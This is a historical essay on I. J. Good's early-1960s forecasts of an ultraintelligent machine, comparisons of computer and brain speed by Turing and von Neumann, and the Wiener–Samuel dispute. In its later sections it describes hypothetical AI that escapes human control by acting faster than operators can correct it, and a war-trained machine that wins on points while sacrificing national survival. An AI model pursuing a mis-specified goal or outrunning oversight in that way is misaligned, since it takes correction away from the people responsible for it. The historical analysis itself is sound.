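# Early-1960s predictions of an intelligence explosion and the computing speeds behind them

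## What was predicted, and three ways to compare a computer's speed with a brain's

Between 1959 and 1965 the British statistician Irving John Good predicted that people would build a machine more intelligent than any human, probably before the end of the twentieth century. He called it an ultraintelligent machine. It would outdo people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, so it would produce a machine better than itself. That machine would do the same, and machine ability would keep rising. Good called this rapid rise the intelligence explosion.

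Later writers quote the wording of Good's 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities" of even the cleverest person. Good judged it "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century. He wrote that it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He also thought that human-level machines, if they came, would soon be surpassed. If engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could fairly probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money.

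Good (1916–2009) came to the subject through codebreaking. The son of Polish Jewish parents in London, he took a doctorate in mathematics at Cambridge and in 1941 joined Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. There he worked with Alan Turing on German naval ciphers and later in the group behind the Colossus computer. After the war he lectured at Manchester while the university was developing one of the first stored-program computers, then returned to government codebreaking until 1959. He was at Oxford and the nearby Atlas Computer Laboratory when the 1965 paper appeared. Two years later he moved to Virginia, and Stanley Kubrick hired him as an adviser on *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

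Several of Good's contemporaries expected something similar, and they often cited a millionfold speed advantage. They wrote either that electronic parts were, or soon would be, about a million times faster than nerve cells, or that computers already did arithmetic about a million times faster than people. Such figures make it easy to assume that a machine's speed advantage over people or nerve cells shows how near it is to surpassing human minds. We can call this assumption the speed criterion. Good did not accept it, and argued in 1965 that even with a millionfold advantage a machine would probably need a vast number of components working simultaneously.

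"A million times faster" can also refer to three different measures of speed. Arithmetic speed is the number of sums a machine or a person completes per second. Switching speed is the number of times per second a single component, such as a transistor or a nerve cell, can change state. Total operation rate is the number of elementary operations that all the parts of a machine or brain together perform per second. Around 1960, the machine was ahead on some of these measures and the brain on others.

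### Arithmetic speed

Multiplying two ten-digit numbers on paper takes a person several minutes. With the school method, they work out a hundred single-digit products, write them in ten rows, and then add up the rows, which involves roughly another hundred digits, with carries throughout.

In a 1953 publicity stunt, six "intelligent adults" raced OARAC, a General Electric computer about to go to the US Air Force, to multiply 8,645,392,175 by itself. According to *1953 OARAC Computer*, which tells the story behind a photograph in the June 1953 *Popular Mechanics*, OARAC took about a thousandth of a second, while the people took between four and a half and eight minutes. All six people got the answer wrong. The closest, Connie Hodgson of Syracuse, missed by a trillion because she forgot to carry a 1.

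By 1960 that was slow for a large computer. The IBM 7090, the company's first commercial scientific mainframe built with transistors, came out at just the time Good was starting to publish on the subject: Computer History Wiki's *IBM 7090* dates the announcement to December 1958 and the first shipment to November 1959. IBM's *7090 Data Processing System* (1959), a bulletin for customers, lists an average of 27.8 millionths of a second for a multiplication, including the time to fetch a number from memory or put one back. The machine handled numbers in words of 36 binary digits. One of those digits holds the sign and the other 35 reach about 34 billion, so any ten-digit number fits. Dividing the volunteers' times by the machine's gives:

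- 270 seconds ÷ 0.0000278 seconds ≈ 9.7 million
- 480 seconds ÷ 0.0000278 seconds ≈ 17.3 million

So the 7090 multiplied roughly ten to seventeen million times faster than General Electric's volunteers, with no penalty for their mistakes.

Addition gives a smaller figure because people are faster at it. In an interview in Computerwoche's *ENIAC co-inventor explodes myths*, J. Presper Eckert, who designed the ENIAC computer with John Mauchly, estimated that a person with pencil and paper adds two ten-digit numbers in about ten seconds. The 7090 needed 4.8 millionths of a second, which made it about two million times faster. ENIAC, unveiled in 1946, took 1/5,000 of a second, according to Time's *Eniac*, so by Eckert's estimate it was already 50,000 times faster than a person. That lead grew about fortyfold over the next thirteen years.

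Machines were a million times as fast as people at multiplication well before the 7090. IBM built the Naval Ordnance Research Calculator, or NORC, as a one-off machine for the US Navy. Time reported that it multiplied two thirteen-digit numbers in 31 millionths of a second. It was built at Columbia University's Watson Laboratory and, according to Columbia, was dedicated on 2 December 1954, with the mathematician John von Neumann as the main speaker. Even if a person could multiply thirteen-digit numbers as quickly as the fastest of the OARAC volunteers multiplied ten-digit ones, NORC would have been 8.7 million times as fast. If a millionfold lead in arithmetic speed had been the test for surpassing human minds, machines would have passed it by the end of 1954, before Good had published any of his predictions.

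The ratio also depends heavily on what one counts. A person working on paper has written down the answer by the time the sum is finished, but NORC still had to print it. Time noted that printing a result took nearly a tenth of a second, and counting the printing cuts NORC's lead from millions to under three thousand. The delay hardly matters in a long calculation where the machine prints only at the end. The precision required matters as well. A slide rule would have given any of the OARAC volunteers the first four digits of the answer very quickly, and if that took ten seconds, the 7090's lead would shrink to about 360,000. Much of the ten-million figure comes from choosing a task that people do very badly and that engineers had built the machine to do.

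Popular writers of the time still liked to open with arithmetic speed. Halacy's *Computers* (1962) begins by telling readers that a computer performs three million operations in the time it takes them to read the sentence. A few pages later, the book calls the computer a high-speed abacus, "accurate and foolproof, but a moron nonetheless". Scientists who knew how fast the machines could add still disagreed about how intelligent they could become. Halacy reported that some leading scientists expected machines to become far smarter than their builders, while others, equally reputable, were sure no machine would ever have an original thought.

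### Switching speed and Turing's margin of safety

Another method compares the switching speed of a computer's parts with that of nerve cells, rather than a whole machine with a person using a pencil. This comparison goes back to the paper in which Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game, a test in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing wrote that the parts of modern machines that can be regarded as counterparts of nerve cells work about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do.

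Turing cited the thousandfold lead while working out what a machine would need to play the imitation game well in fifty years' time, and he did not count speed among the things still missing. The lead gave a "margin of safety", enough to absorb whatever speed the machine might lose in imitating a brain, and engineers probably had no need to make machines faster at all. On this view, machines were already fast enough, and their extra speed did not bring them any closer to the goal.

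Turing cited estimates of the brain's storage capacity that ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. He leaned towards the low end and suspected that most of the store held visual impressions, with only a very small fraction used for the higher kinds of thinking. He wrote that he would be surprised if satisfactory play in the imitation game took more than 10⁹ binary digits, at any rate against a blind man. For scale, he gave the capacity of the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* as 2 × 10⁹. A store of 10⁷ was practicable with the techniques of 1950. His machine was therefore about a hundred times short of memory, although part for part it was a thousand times faster than it had to be.

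A decade later, the 7090's fast memory was still far short of Turing's 10⁹ binary digits. It held 32,768 words of 36 digits, or about 1.2 million digits in all, a little more than a thousandth of what he wanted. Magnetic tape could hold the rest. IBM's printed figures imply that a reel held around 95 million binary digits at the higher density, so eleven reels would have been enough, and a full installation could run eighty tape drives. But the faster drive took more than four minutes to read a reel from end to end, so a machine that had to search tape to recall a word would have answered too slowly to pass as human for long in the imitation game.

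Turing worried most about the remaining item on the list. He called the problem "mainly one of programming" and estimated the labour. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so he thought about sixty workers, keeping at it for fifty years, might finish the job "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He did not show his working, but it is easy to reconstruct. At a thousand digits a day, a program that filled his storage estimate of 10⁹ digits would take a million working days. Sixty people working for fifty years supply three thousand years of work, so each would have to work about 333 days a year.

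He thought a quicker method was desirable, and proposed writing a much simpler program, like a child's mind, and then teaching it. No increase in switching speed would have shortened the fifty years, because the work was limited by how fast people could write down what the machine should do.

The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch gave a figure similar to Turing's, putting nerve cells at about a thousandth of the speed of vacuum tubes, which did the switching in computers before transistors. He added that a nerve cell can sometimes send 200 pulses a second but usually averages nearer 20. The difference matters when estimating how much a whole brain does, because switching speed measures how fast a part can work, and parts of both brains and machines work below that speed most of the time.

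### Von Neumann's comparison of parts

The fullest comparison from the period is in von Neumann's *The Computer and the Brain* (1958). The standard design of the digital computer is named after von Neumann. In this design, a single memory holds both the program and the numbers, and the machine works through its instructions in order. According to his widow's account, reproduced in MacTutor's *Von Neumann Silliman lectures*, Yale University invited him early in 1955 to give its Silliman Lectures the following spring. He had just joined the US Atomic Energy Commission, and he accepted on condition that the lectures take no more than a week. He fell ill and never gave them. Yale published the unfinished manuscript the year after his death.

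Von Neumann began by noting that a nerve cell has no single speed, a difficulty Turing had passed over in his single sentence. When a pulse arrives at a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, the receiving cell can fire within a few ten-thousandths of a second. But it is then fatigued, and about fifteen thousandths of a second must pass before an ordinary stimulus will make it fire normally again. Crossing the synapse takes only one or two per cent of this cycle, and recovery takes the rest. Von Neumann argued that the whole cycle was the fairer measure, since the figures for vacuum tubes and transistors also included their recovery. In large machines, those parts had a cycle of between one millionth and one ten-millionth of a second. He divided the nerve cell's cycle by theirs and concluded that the artificial parts were ten thousand to a hundred thousand times faster.

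That is ten to a hundred times Turing's figure, and part of the difference comes from how a nerve cell's speed is defined. If von Neumann had based that speed on the time to cross a synapse, the lead would have dropped to between a few hundred and a few thousand times.

A millionfold advantage in switching speed was still a forecast in 1958, and neither man gave that figure, though it can be worked out from von Neumann's book. He expected parts with a cycle of between a hundred-millionth and a billionth of a second within a decade. A nerve cell takes fifteen thousandths of a second, so a part with a cycle of a hundred-millionth of a second would be 1.5 million times faster. For arithmetic speed, a figure of a million was already some years out of date.

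Von Neumann then compared the parts by volume and energy use, and the nerve cell did better on both by a factor of roughly a hundred million to a billion. He took the brain to have a volume of about a litre and about ten billion nerve cells, which gives each cell a ten-millionth of a cubic centimetre. Even when packed as tightly as engineers could manage, the electronics of the day took up ten to a hundred cubic centimetres for each active part. The brain ran on about ten watts, or a billionth of a watt per cell, while a vacuum tube used five to ten watts and a transistor as little as a tenth of a watt.

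By these ratios, a space the size of a skull would have held between ten and a hundred working parts made with 1950s electronics. A machine with as many transistors as the brain has nerve cells would have filled at least 100,000 cubic metres and drawn a billion watts. Halacy mentions early plans for a machine with the brain's capacity that would have been roughly the size of the Pentagon and needed its own Niagara for power and cooling. Von Neumann's figures suggest that this was not much of an exaggeration.

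He divided the brain's advantage in size by the machine's advantage in speed. The brain's parts were a hundred million to a billion times smaller, while the machine's parts were ten thousand to a hundred thousand times faster. Although each nerve cell was slower, so many more fit in the same volume that together they could perform about ten thousand times as many elementary actions per second as vacuum tubes or transistors. The ratio was about the same for equal amounts of energy.

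Von Neumann concluded from these numbers that a huge supply of slow, tiny parts that use little energy is best used by running as many as possible at once, while a few thousand fast, bulky parts that use much more energy are best reused one step after another. He therefore expected large and efficient natural systems to be highly parallel and large and efficient artificial ones to be more nearly serial. If each nerve cell needs a few ten-thousandths of a second to set off the next, a signal can pass through a chain of only a few thousand cells in a second, while electronic parts could manage a chain of a million or more. The brain must therefore do whatever a person does in one second, such as recognising a face or finding a word, in comparatively few successive steps, with a great deal happening at each. The commentary *Von Neumann on the brain* (2015) notes that a conventional computer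 built from parts as slow as nerve cells would take eons over calculations that brains perform routinely.

Von Neumann's ten-thousandfold figure comes from dividing the size factor by the speed factor, which assumes that a thousand slow parts can replace one part that is a thousand times faster. He cautioned that often they cannot, because some operations need the results of earlier ones. Conversely, a machine that does a parallel task one piece at a time must store its intermediate results, which takes memory. He concluded that brains and computers probably differ in the logic of their procedures as well as in their hardware, and that the machine would need more memory. This is close to Turing's diagnosis, though von Neumann started from a different place. He also warned that the comparison was fairly superficial and that later work might revise it. In an earlier lecture, *The General and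 Logical Theory of Automata*, he had described natural organisms as much more complicated than artificial automata and much less well understood in detail, and he did not retract that view in the book.

### Total operation rate

Von Neumann's ten-thousandfold figure compares computers and brains at equal volume or equal power. It does not compare an actual computer with an actual brain, and a large computer of 1960 took up much more room than a head. Comparing total operation rates requires adding up the whole of each, and therefore deciding what to count.

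One way to compare the two is to count every part at its top speed. *IBM 709 and 7090/7094* reports that the 7090 had more than 50,000 transistors. If each changed state one to ten million times per second, together they would make 50 billion to 500 billion changes per second. Ten billion nerve cells, each firing as often as von Neumann's cycle permits, would produce about 670 billion pulses per second. By this count the brain is 1.3 to 13 times as fast as the computer, so the two are fairly close.

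But that count overstates the 7090's useful output, because a serial computer leaves most of its parts idle at any given moment. The 7090 performed about 208,000 additions a second on words of 36 binary digits, or 7.5 million additions of single binary digits. Nerve cells don't fire at their maximum rate either. At McCulloch's average of 20 pulses a second, ten billion of them send 200 billion pulses a second. On this comparison, the brain is about 27,000 times as fast as the computer.

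Each pulse arrives at many synapses, and von Neumann suspected that a cell's response could depend on which synapses received pulses and where on the cell they lay, as well as on the number of pulses. If so, it is better to count each arrival at a synapse as the elementary operation, rather than the pulse itself. He spoke of perhaps hundreds of synapses on a single cell, which would raise the brain's lead to several million to one. But the lead could also be smaller than 27,000 to one. Nobody knew how much of the brain's activity a well-designed machine would need to reproduce, and adding two binary digits takes several switching actions, so the 27,000 figure favours the brain in that respect. The estimates show that the brain had the advantage, but they range from near parity to several million to one depending on how an operation is defined, which is too wide a range to support a date for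 anything.

The table below uses the middle count for the total operation rate, nerve pulses against additions of single binary digits.

| Measure | What it compares | Machine-to-human ratio around 1960 | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed | IBM 7090 and a person with pencil and paper | 10–17 million to 1 for multiplication; 2 million to 1 for addition | Machine |
| Switching speed | One vacuum tube or transistor and one nerve cell | 1,000 to 1 by Turing's estimate of 1950; 10,000–100,000 to 1 by von Neumann's of 1958 | Machine |
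| Total operation rate | IBM 7090 and a whole brain | 1 to 27,000 | Brain |

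## Good's first dates: the papers of 1959 and 1962

On 17 December 1958 Good gave a lecture to IBM's researchers at Yorktown Heights, New York, and near the end he predicted a date for the artificial brain. IBM issued the text the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good 1959). It dealt mostly with the perceptron, a network of artificial nerve cells that its inventor, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, hoped would learn to tell shapes apart without being programmed to. Good liked the idea better than the results. Rosenblatt had withdrawn his theorems, nobody had properly reported the experiments, and Good had heard only a rumour that a perceptron could distinguish squares from circles, so his forecast owed very little to any working machine.

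Good told his audience that people had devised tools to aid thought for over two thousand years, but that many scientists began to suspect robots might be feasible only when electronic computers arrived. Programmers had not yet made a computer do much that was close to thinking. The case for feasibility, given on the first page, was mainly that electronics offered "a very rapid and reliable method of handling information". Good treated speed as a reason to think robots were feasible, which is a much weaker claim than the speed criterion.

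He had drawn this distinction before, in a review of a book on calculating machines by the physicist Douglas Hartree (Good, 1951, in *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books*). Hartree had an open mind on whether future machines might think for themselves. Good replied that if they could, machines designed before 1948 presumably could too, though perhaps inconveniently. He saw it as a question of finding a suitable program. ENIAC was one of those older machines, so on this view 5,000 additions a second might be enough. He thought a machine would probably go from being a person's intellectual inferior to their superior once it could program itself. He later cited this page of the review when he wrote about the explosion.

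### Twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half

Good offered a date in 1958 for a practical reason: anyone deciding how much to spend on artificial brains had to guess the chances of success. His guess for "a really useful artificial brain" was 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". Counting from the lecture:

- 20 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 13 years, which gives 1972
- 20 × 1.5 = 30 years, which gives the end of 1988, or 1989 if we count from publication

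Good's central estimate is 1978 or 1979. He set the range by multiplying and dividing by the same number, so it extends ten years after that estimate but less than seven years before it.

The guess was also conditional on someone building such a brain within the next hundred years, which Good thought "odds on", meaning more likely than not. The forecast is therefore weaker than it looks. To use invented numbers, if he had put the chance of success within the century at 60 per cent, and the chance that such a success would come by 1989 at 80 per cent, the overall chance of an artificial brain by 1989 would be 48 per cent, slightly worse than even.

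Good gave the number of nerve cells in the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain, as a reason to doubt an early date. He put the number at about five billion and added that the chimpanzee has almost as many. He did not explain why this mattered, but one implication is that engineers aiming only for a chimpanzee's intelligence would need almost as many parts. Another is that the number of cells does little to explain why people are cleverer than chimpanzees, which makes counting parts less useful.

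On the other side, Good listed several advantages of electronics. Electronic units might be more reliable than nerve cells, "perhaps a million times as fast in ten years time", and also very small and cheap. The million was a forecast of switching speed. He did not explain how he got this figure, but he assumed that a nerve cell needs about a thousandth of a second before it can fire again, so the electronic parts would have to work in a billionth of a second. That was the fastest that von Neumann expected within a decade.

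He wrote at greater length about evolution. It had produced the brain by a process that was "extremely wasteful and blind", while engineers could choose intelligently among their designs. Turing had made the same point in 1950, writing that natural selection is a slow way to find good variations, and that an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change to fix it. Good then raised objections to his own argument. Evolution had also had an enormous time and area to work in, and it might even be easier to make life from chemicals than to make an artificial brain. But he added that programmers had already had some limited success in simulating intelligence on ordinary computers, and that they could study conscious thought by introspection, while a biochemist could not use that method to study life.

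In the lecture, Good also argued for the brain's way of working, which he called "parallel working". He reasoned from a method of indexing documents on punched cards. The indexer gives each term a random set of holes and punches each document's card with the sets for all its terms, letting the sets overlap. The method works best when about half the positions on a card are punched, because that allows the greatest variety of patterns. Good thought nerve cells would work in a similar way, with a reasonable proportion active at once, instead of one cell for each concept. For example, twenty cells can represent only twenty concepts if each concept has its own cell, but there are 184,756 ways to choose ten active cells out of twenty. Good wrote that parallel working was probably an advantage the brain had over existing general-purpose computers.

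Good therefore guessed that efficient intelligent machines would eventually combine a general-purpose computer with networks whose connections were partly random. The computer would do the parts of thinking that people had completely analysed, and the networks would do the rest, much as a person's conscious and unconscious minds divide the work.

### The explosion and the critical size

Good wrote that once engineers had a good enough machine, "say at a cost of $100,000,000", they could set it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would clearly occur. People would hand all problems of science and technology over to machines and would no longer need to work. Whether this led to a Utopia or the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. The hundred million dollars, a thousand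 times the grant that Rosenblatt's publicity had attracted, looks like a round number chosen for the sake of argument.

Good expected the change to be abrupt. He thought it probable that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was "somewhere near to the critical size". The term comes from nuclear physics, where a stray neutron sets off a disturbance that dies away in a pile of uranium below the critical size but grows in a larger one. Turing had applied the idea to minds, saying that most people, given an idea, produce on average less than one in return, while in a few minds a single idea leads to a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made to work like those few. Good applied the threshold to the size of the machine instead of the flow of ideas. If he was right, there would be only a very short time between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly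 good ones.

Good concluded that simulating intelligence on ordinary computers was especially important work, because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

Good never defined "really useful", and the phrase alone could mean something modest. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early AI forecasts back to their original texts, took Good to be predicting both human-level machines and an intelligence explosion within a few decades. That reading fits the lecture. If no artificial brain is useful until it is near the critical size, and good machines multiply soon after that size is reached, then the first useful brain and the explosion must come close together, and 1972–1989 is roughly the range for both.

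Good gave almost no evidence for a critical size, though, and he also said that programs on ordinary computers had met with limited success, which suggests that usefulness can arrive gradually. The idea also made his date hard to check in advance. Someone who found only feeble artificial brains in 1970 could not have told whether the project was failing or was just short of the threshold. Three years after the lecture was published, Good passed on a related warning from R. A. Fairthorne that experiments on artificial nerve networks could be very misleading when the networks had too few components.

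### From a lizard to a baby Newton

Good returned to the subject in *The Scientist Speculates*, a collection he edited with two colleagues. He began his own contribution, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, by noting that computers could already play draughts and prove elementary theorems, sometimes more neatly than the programmers would have done. Better computers and better programming were both speeding up the work, he wrote, "especially the latter". Programmers could now change a program in minutes instead of weeks, and he expected research on artificial intelligence to grow exponentially for about eight years.

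Good thought that programming might still not be enough, and that engineers might have to build machines structured partly like the brain, with random-looking networks and a lot of parallel processing. People would train such a machine as they train a baby, first by demonstration, reward and punishment, and later also by talking to it. This is close to Turing's proposal to build a child's mind and educate it. Good added an argument about how hard the child's mind would be to build.

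A baby, he reasoned, is the product of billions of years of evolution, but its ancestors spent only a million of those years in human form. That is at most a tenth of one per cent of the time. Most of the difficulty must therefore lie far below the human level, and the main problem was to build or program a machine with the "latent intelligence of a small lizard". The rest of the climb was a matter of money:

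| Step | What Good expected it to take |
|---|---|
| A small lizard | The main problem |
| A human baby | Many times the expense of the lizard |
| A "baby Newton", or better | A further small percentage on the cost |
| A larger and far more economical machine | Educate the baby Newton, teach it how it is built, and ask it for a design |

The first part of this argument uses the age of each ability to measure how hard it is to build. But Good himself had called evolution wasteful and blind, and if it is, the time it took is a poor guide to the time an engineer would need. He remarked that a small lizard is totally unable to play draughts, but computers could already play draughts and nobody could build the lizard. Programmers had started with abilities that evolution produced last. This could support Good, since it suggests that the lizard really was the hard part. But it also means that draughts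 programs and theorem provers, his best evidence of progress, gave little indication of how close anyone was to building the lizard.

The next steps in Good's argument rely on size. He thought the lizard was held back by its small brain, so a larger version of the same machine should do better. In a note he considered the objection that a brain with too many nerve cells might become impossible to organise, as businesses and countries can, and that this might be why people in general are not much cleverer than they are. He found other explanations more acceptable, and they involved limits that would not apply to a machine. A human head may already be about as large as it can be without making its owner top-heavy, and nerve cells may be as small as they can be without too much noise in their signals.

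At the top of the ladder, Good expected "an explosive development in science", with progress far faster than ever before and giant strides in medicine every month. An editor of the volume objected, in a bracketed comment at the end of the essay, that some problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time over them. The editor's example was psychical research, but the objection does not depend on it, because a machine that quickly designs better machines may still have to wait for an experiment.

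### A date of 1978 and a price

"For what it is worth", Good wrote, he guessed that all this would happen in 1978. The date had not moved, since 1978 is exactly twenty years after the IBM lecture, but this time he gave no margin of error. He put a wide margin on the cost instead. In Muehlhauser's transcription the figure is 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars, which works out as follows:

- 10^7.7 ≈ $50 million at the low end
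- 10^8.7 ≈ $500 million in the middle
- 10^9.7 ≈ $5 billion at the high end

The middle figure is five times the 1959 figure of a hundred million, and the top of the range is a hundred times the bottom. Good thought the machine would be well worth its cost.

He explained the high price by the complexity of the human cortex, which he wrote has some ten billion nerve cells, each with perhaps a hundred dendrites, the branches on which a cell receives signals. At $500 million, that comes to five cents a cell. In 1959 he had put the whole brain at ten billion cells and the cortex at half that, with between 20 and 80 dendrites per cell, so part of the increase in price may come from his higher counts.

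### How speed entered the estimate

Good mentioned the speed of electronics only after giving the cost. Future components would work about a million times as fast as a nerve cell, so, he wrote, "I may have overestimated the cost." He did not explain how the higher speed would lower the cost. The reconstruction below fills in the missing steps, and none of its arithmetic is his.

In the thousandth of a second that a nerve cell needs before it can fire again, a part that is a million times faster can perform a million operations. It could work out what one nerve cell will do next, store the answer, go on to the second cell, and continue through a million cells before the first was ready to fire again. One fast part would then do the work of a million slow ones by taking them in turn, an arrangement we can call time-sharing. The number of parts needed falls accordingly:

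10^10 nerve cells ÷ 10^6 cells per part = 10^4 parts

Ten thousand parts would cost $500 at five cents each and $10 million at $1,000 each, and even the larger sum is only a fiftieth of Good's middle estimate. The IBM 7090 had five times as many transistors. In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann put even the computers of 1948 at a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of elements. On this arithmetic, engineers had been building machines with about enough parts for a brain since the 1940s, and needed only to make the parts faster. Good wrote only that he "may" have overestimated, and he did not change the estimate.

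He had good reason to be cautious, because the arithmetic takes several things for granted.

It assumes first that somebody knows the brain's wiring. A part can't compute what a nerve cell will do next without data on which other cells feed into it and how strongly. Muehlhauser quotes Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, making this objection in 1961. Shannon told a panel that a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate a brain exactly, but only if someone could describe the brain in every detail, and "we do not know the circuitry in detail". Two years later he wrote that even with ten billion circuit elements, nobody would know how to connect them.

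In the IBM lecture, Good suggested that engineers might copy the brain's structure without understanding it. They could start with random connections, since a large enough random network would contain every network anyone would need, and rely on training instead of a wiring diagram to pick out the useful ones. But time-sharing makes training slow. A machine that needs a full thousandth of a second to work through all its simulated nerve cells runs at the same pace as a brain, so it would learn no faster than a child. Builders could use a millionfold speed advantage to reduce the number of parts or to make the machine think faster, but they could not use all of it for both.

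The arithmetic also assumes that a machine can process the cells in sequence, using one operation for each. Processing them in sequence is reasonable. McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts had described simplified nerve cells that act in separate steps of time, a model Good mentioned in his lecture. If each cell's next state depends only on what the others did one step earlier, a machine can take the cells in any order. One operation per cell is harder to defend. A cell with a hundred dendrites has to combine a hundred inputs, and if each input takes one operation, a fast part can serve only ten thousand cells. The machine then needs a million parts. A better program could ignore inputs that carry no pulse. At McCulloch's average of 20 pulses a second from each cell, this would reduce the number of parts to about 20,000, assuming that the program spent no time finding out which cells had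 fired. Shannon warned that such overheads are usually large, because a machine that imitates another has to keep translating the other machine's workings into its own and generally runs much more slowly.

Memory would cost far more than the fast parts. In a brain, a connection is a physical junction between two cells, so nothing has to record where it leads. A time-shared machine has no such junctions and must look each connection up in a list. Ten billion cells with a hundred connections each make a trillion connections. Identifying one cell among ten billion takes about 33 binary digits, so the list would fill some 33 trillion digits, 28 million times the fast memory of a 7090. For the list alone to fit within $500 million, each digit could cost at most about 0.0015 cents. Good's lecture also contains a possible way round this problem. He suggested using a fixed rule to generate connections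 that only look random, and a machine could recompute them whenever it needed them. It would still have to store the strength of every connection that training had changed.

Finally, the parts have to exchange results. Ten billion cells sending 20 pulses a second to a hundred destinations each make 20 trillion deliveries a second. The brain has a separate path from each cell to each of its destinations. Ten thousand electronic parts would each have to handle two billion deliveries a second. A part that took a billionth of a second to accept each delivery could handle only half that many one at a time, even if memory access took no time.

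These conditions explain why a millionfold gain in speed does not produce a millionfold saving. They also fit the rest of the essay, in which Good recommended parallel working and never proposed a small, very fast machine that would imitate the brain one cell at a time. He thought speed might lower the cost of a machine he had designed for other reasons. By 1965 he had dropped the low price and allowed ten dollars for each artificial nerve cell, or a hundred billion dollars in all, which was two hundred times his middle figure of 1962.

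### Fast but uninspired machines

Good acknowledged that he might be wrong about the explosion. In that case, he thought, people might have to make do with machines that were "merely fantastically useful", combining a little intelligence with an immense memory. These machines would almost certainly transform scientific research and trading. They would also translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, but most of the results would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted people.

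In this outcome, electronics are as fast as Good had forecast, but machines still fall short of the best human minds. Since he considered this possible, he cannot have believed that enough speed would guarantee machines that matched those minds. He thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no such ceiling. If it did, he thought the best hope for an explosive advance in the sciences and arts would be to breed men and women of greater genius than any yet known, and he suggested that they might then find a way past the ceiling.

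## The dispute of 1960–1964 over whether speed makes a machine superior

Good saw fast components mainly as a way to make an artificial brain cheaper. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thought speed could be dangerous even in a machine with very little intelligence. He had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. He made this argument about speed at a meeting of American scientists in Chicago on 27 December 1959, and the journal *Science* printed a version in May 1960.

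### Wiener: too fast to correct

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, allowed that people might eventually come to understand any machine they could build, but understanding it might take longer than running it, perhaps generations longer. Machines already worked far faster than people on a limited range of tasks, so one could finish a job before anyone understood how it was doing it, and human criticism would come too late. Wiener compared this to driving, where the car may hit a wall before the driver can react. The car has no intelligence, but at 100 kilometres an hour it travels about 28 metres a second, so a driver who takes a second and a half to react covers some 42 metres before braking.

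We can restate Wiener's argument with two quantities of our own, neither of which measures intelligence. Let D be the time a machine needs to do irreversible damage, and R the time its operators need to notice the trouble, understand it and step in. The operators lose control whenever R is greater than D. Making the machine faster shortens D, and R is longer when the operators understand the machine poorly.

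Wiener thought that machines that learn would make R longer, and gave a draughts program as his example. The simplest game-playing program gives numerical weights to things like captured pieces and freedom of movement, then picks the legal move with the highest total. A learning program also stops now and then to review past games and change its weights to the ones that best fit the wins. Wiener reported that after ten to twenty hours of this, a draughts program could beat the person who had written it. Its designer knew the rule for changing the weights but no longer had a working understanding of how the machine reached a particular move.

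Operators also need information that tells them when to use a switch. Wiener compared operators without it to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because no signals tell him where his limbs are. In another of his examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output might bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that people who use a machine too fast to interrupt had better make certain beforehand that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire".

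The bottle factory is an odd example of speed, though. Anyone can watch bottles come off a production line, and the owner is in trouble because he learns about the market late. A human manager who followed the same order would have ruined him just as surely. Wiener himself wrote that such problems arise whenever two controllers work on very different time scales, whichever is faster. He thought that in science the person is the faster one. Fifty years of science are like a day in someone's life, so a scientist can see only a small part of what the work will lead to.

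Wiener's military example depends much more on speed. He thought it quite likely that someone would use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine would have to learn from war games, because no one could train it on real nuclear wars. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, which leaves very little time to find a mistake in the scoring.

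Wiener judged the brain far more efficient than the computer at the higher levels of logic, because it could reorganise itself and did not have to rely on accuracy and speed. He expected the brain to keep an advantage at some level for a long time, although that level might keep rising. In a February 1964 interview with U.S. News & World Report, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he said that computers were extremely good at working rapidly on well-presented data but could not compare with people on data that "haven't yet jelled". Asked whether machines might learn more than people, he said they certainly would not for a long time, if ever.

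### Samuel: nothing comes out that nobody put in

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a draughts program that learned to beat him, published a refutation in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In the passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and, malfunctions aside, produces nothing that people did not put into it. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, either specified in advance or derived from those by rules the programmer also specified. Anyone who believes otherwise, he wrote, must believe in magic or hold that the human will is an illusion.

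Samuel was replying to Wiener's claim that machines can be original. Wiener had rejected the idea that a machine can produce only what someone put into it, and had cited draughts programs as evidence. But both men could agree that Samuel had supplied the rule for learning, and that the rule, applied to many games, produced play he did not foresee. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, whose preface is dated August 1963, Wiener defined learning in a way that does not require a will. By his definition, a system learns if it adjusts how it turns incoming messages into outgoing ones so as to do better by some criterion. He also wrote, more cautiously than in 1960, that Samuel's program "learns, or at least appears to learn". Wiener was right if "original" means unforeseen by the programmer, but if it means having purposes of one's own, the program gives no reason to doubt Samuel.

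Samuel's argument weakens the point about timing much less. The bottle factory, which also has no will, ruins its owner by carrying out his order to make as many bottles as possible. Samuel allowed for "subsidiary intentions" that follow from the programmer's own by fixed rules, but a programmer may need years to work out by hand what those rules imply. People could therefore be too late to stop the machine even if everything in the quoted passage is true.

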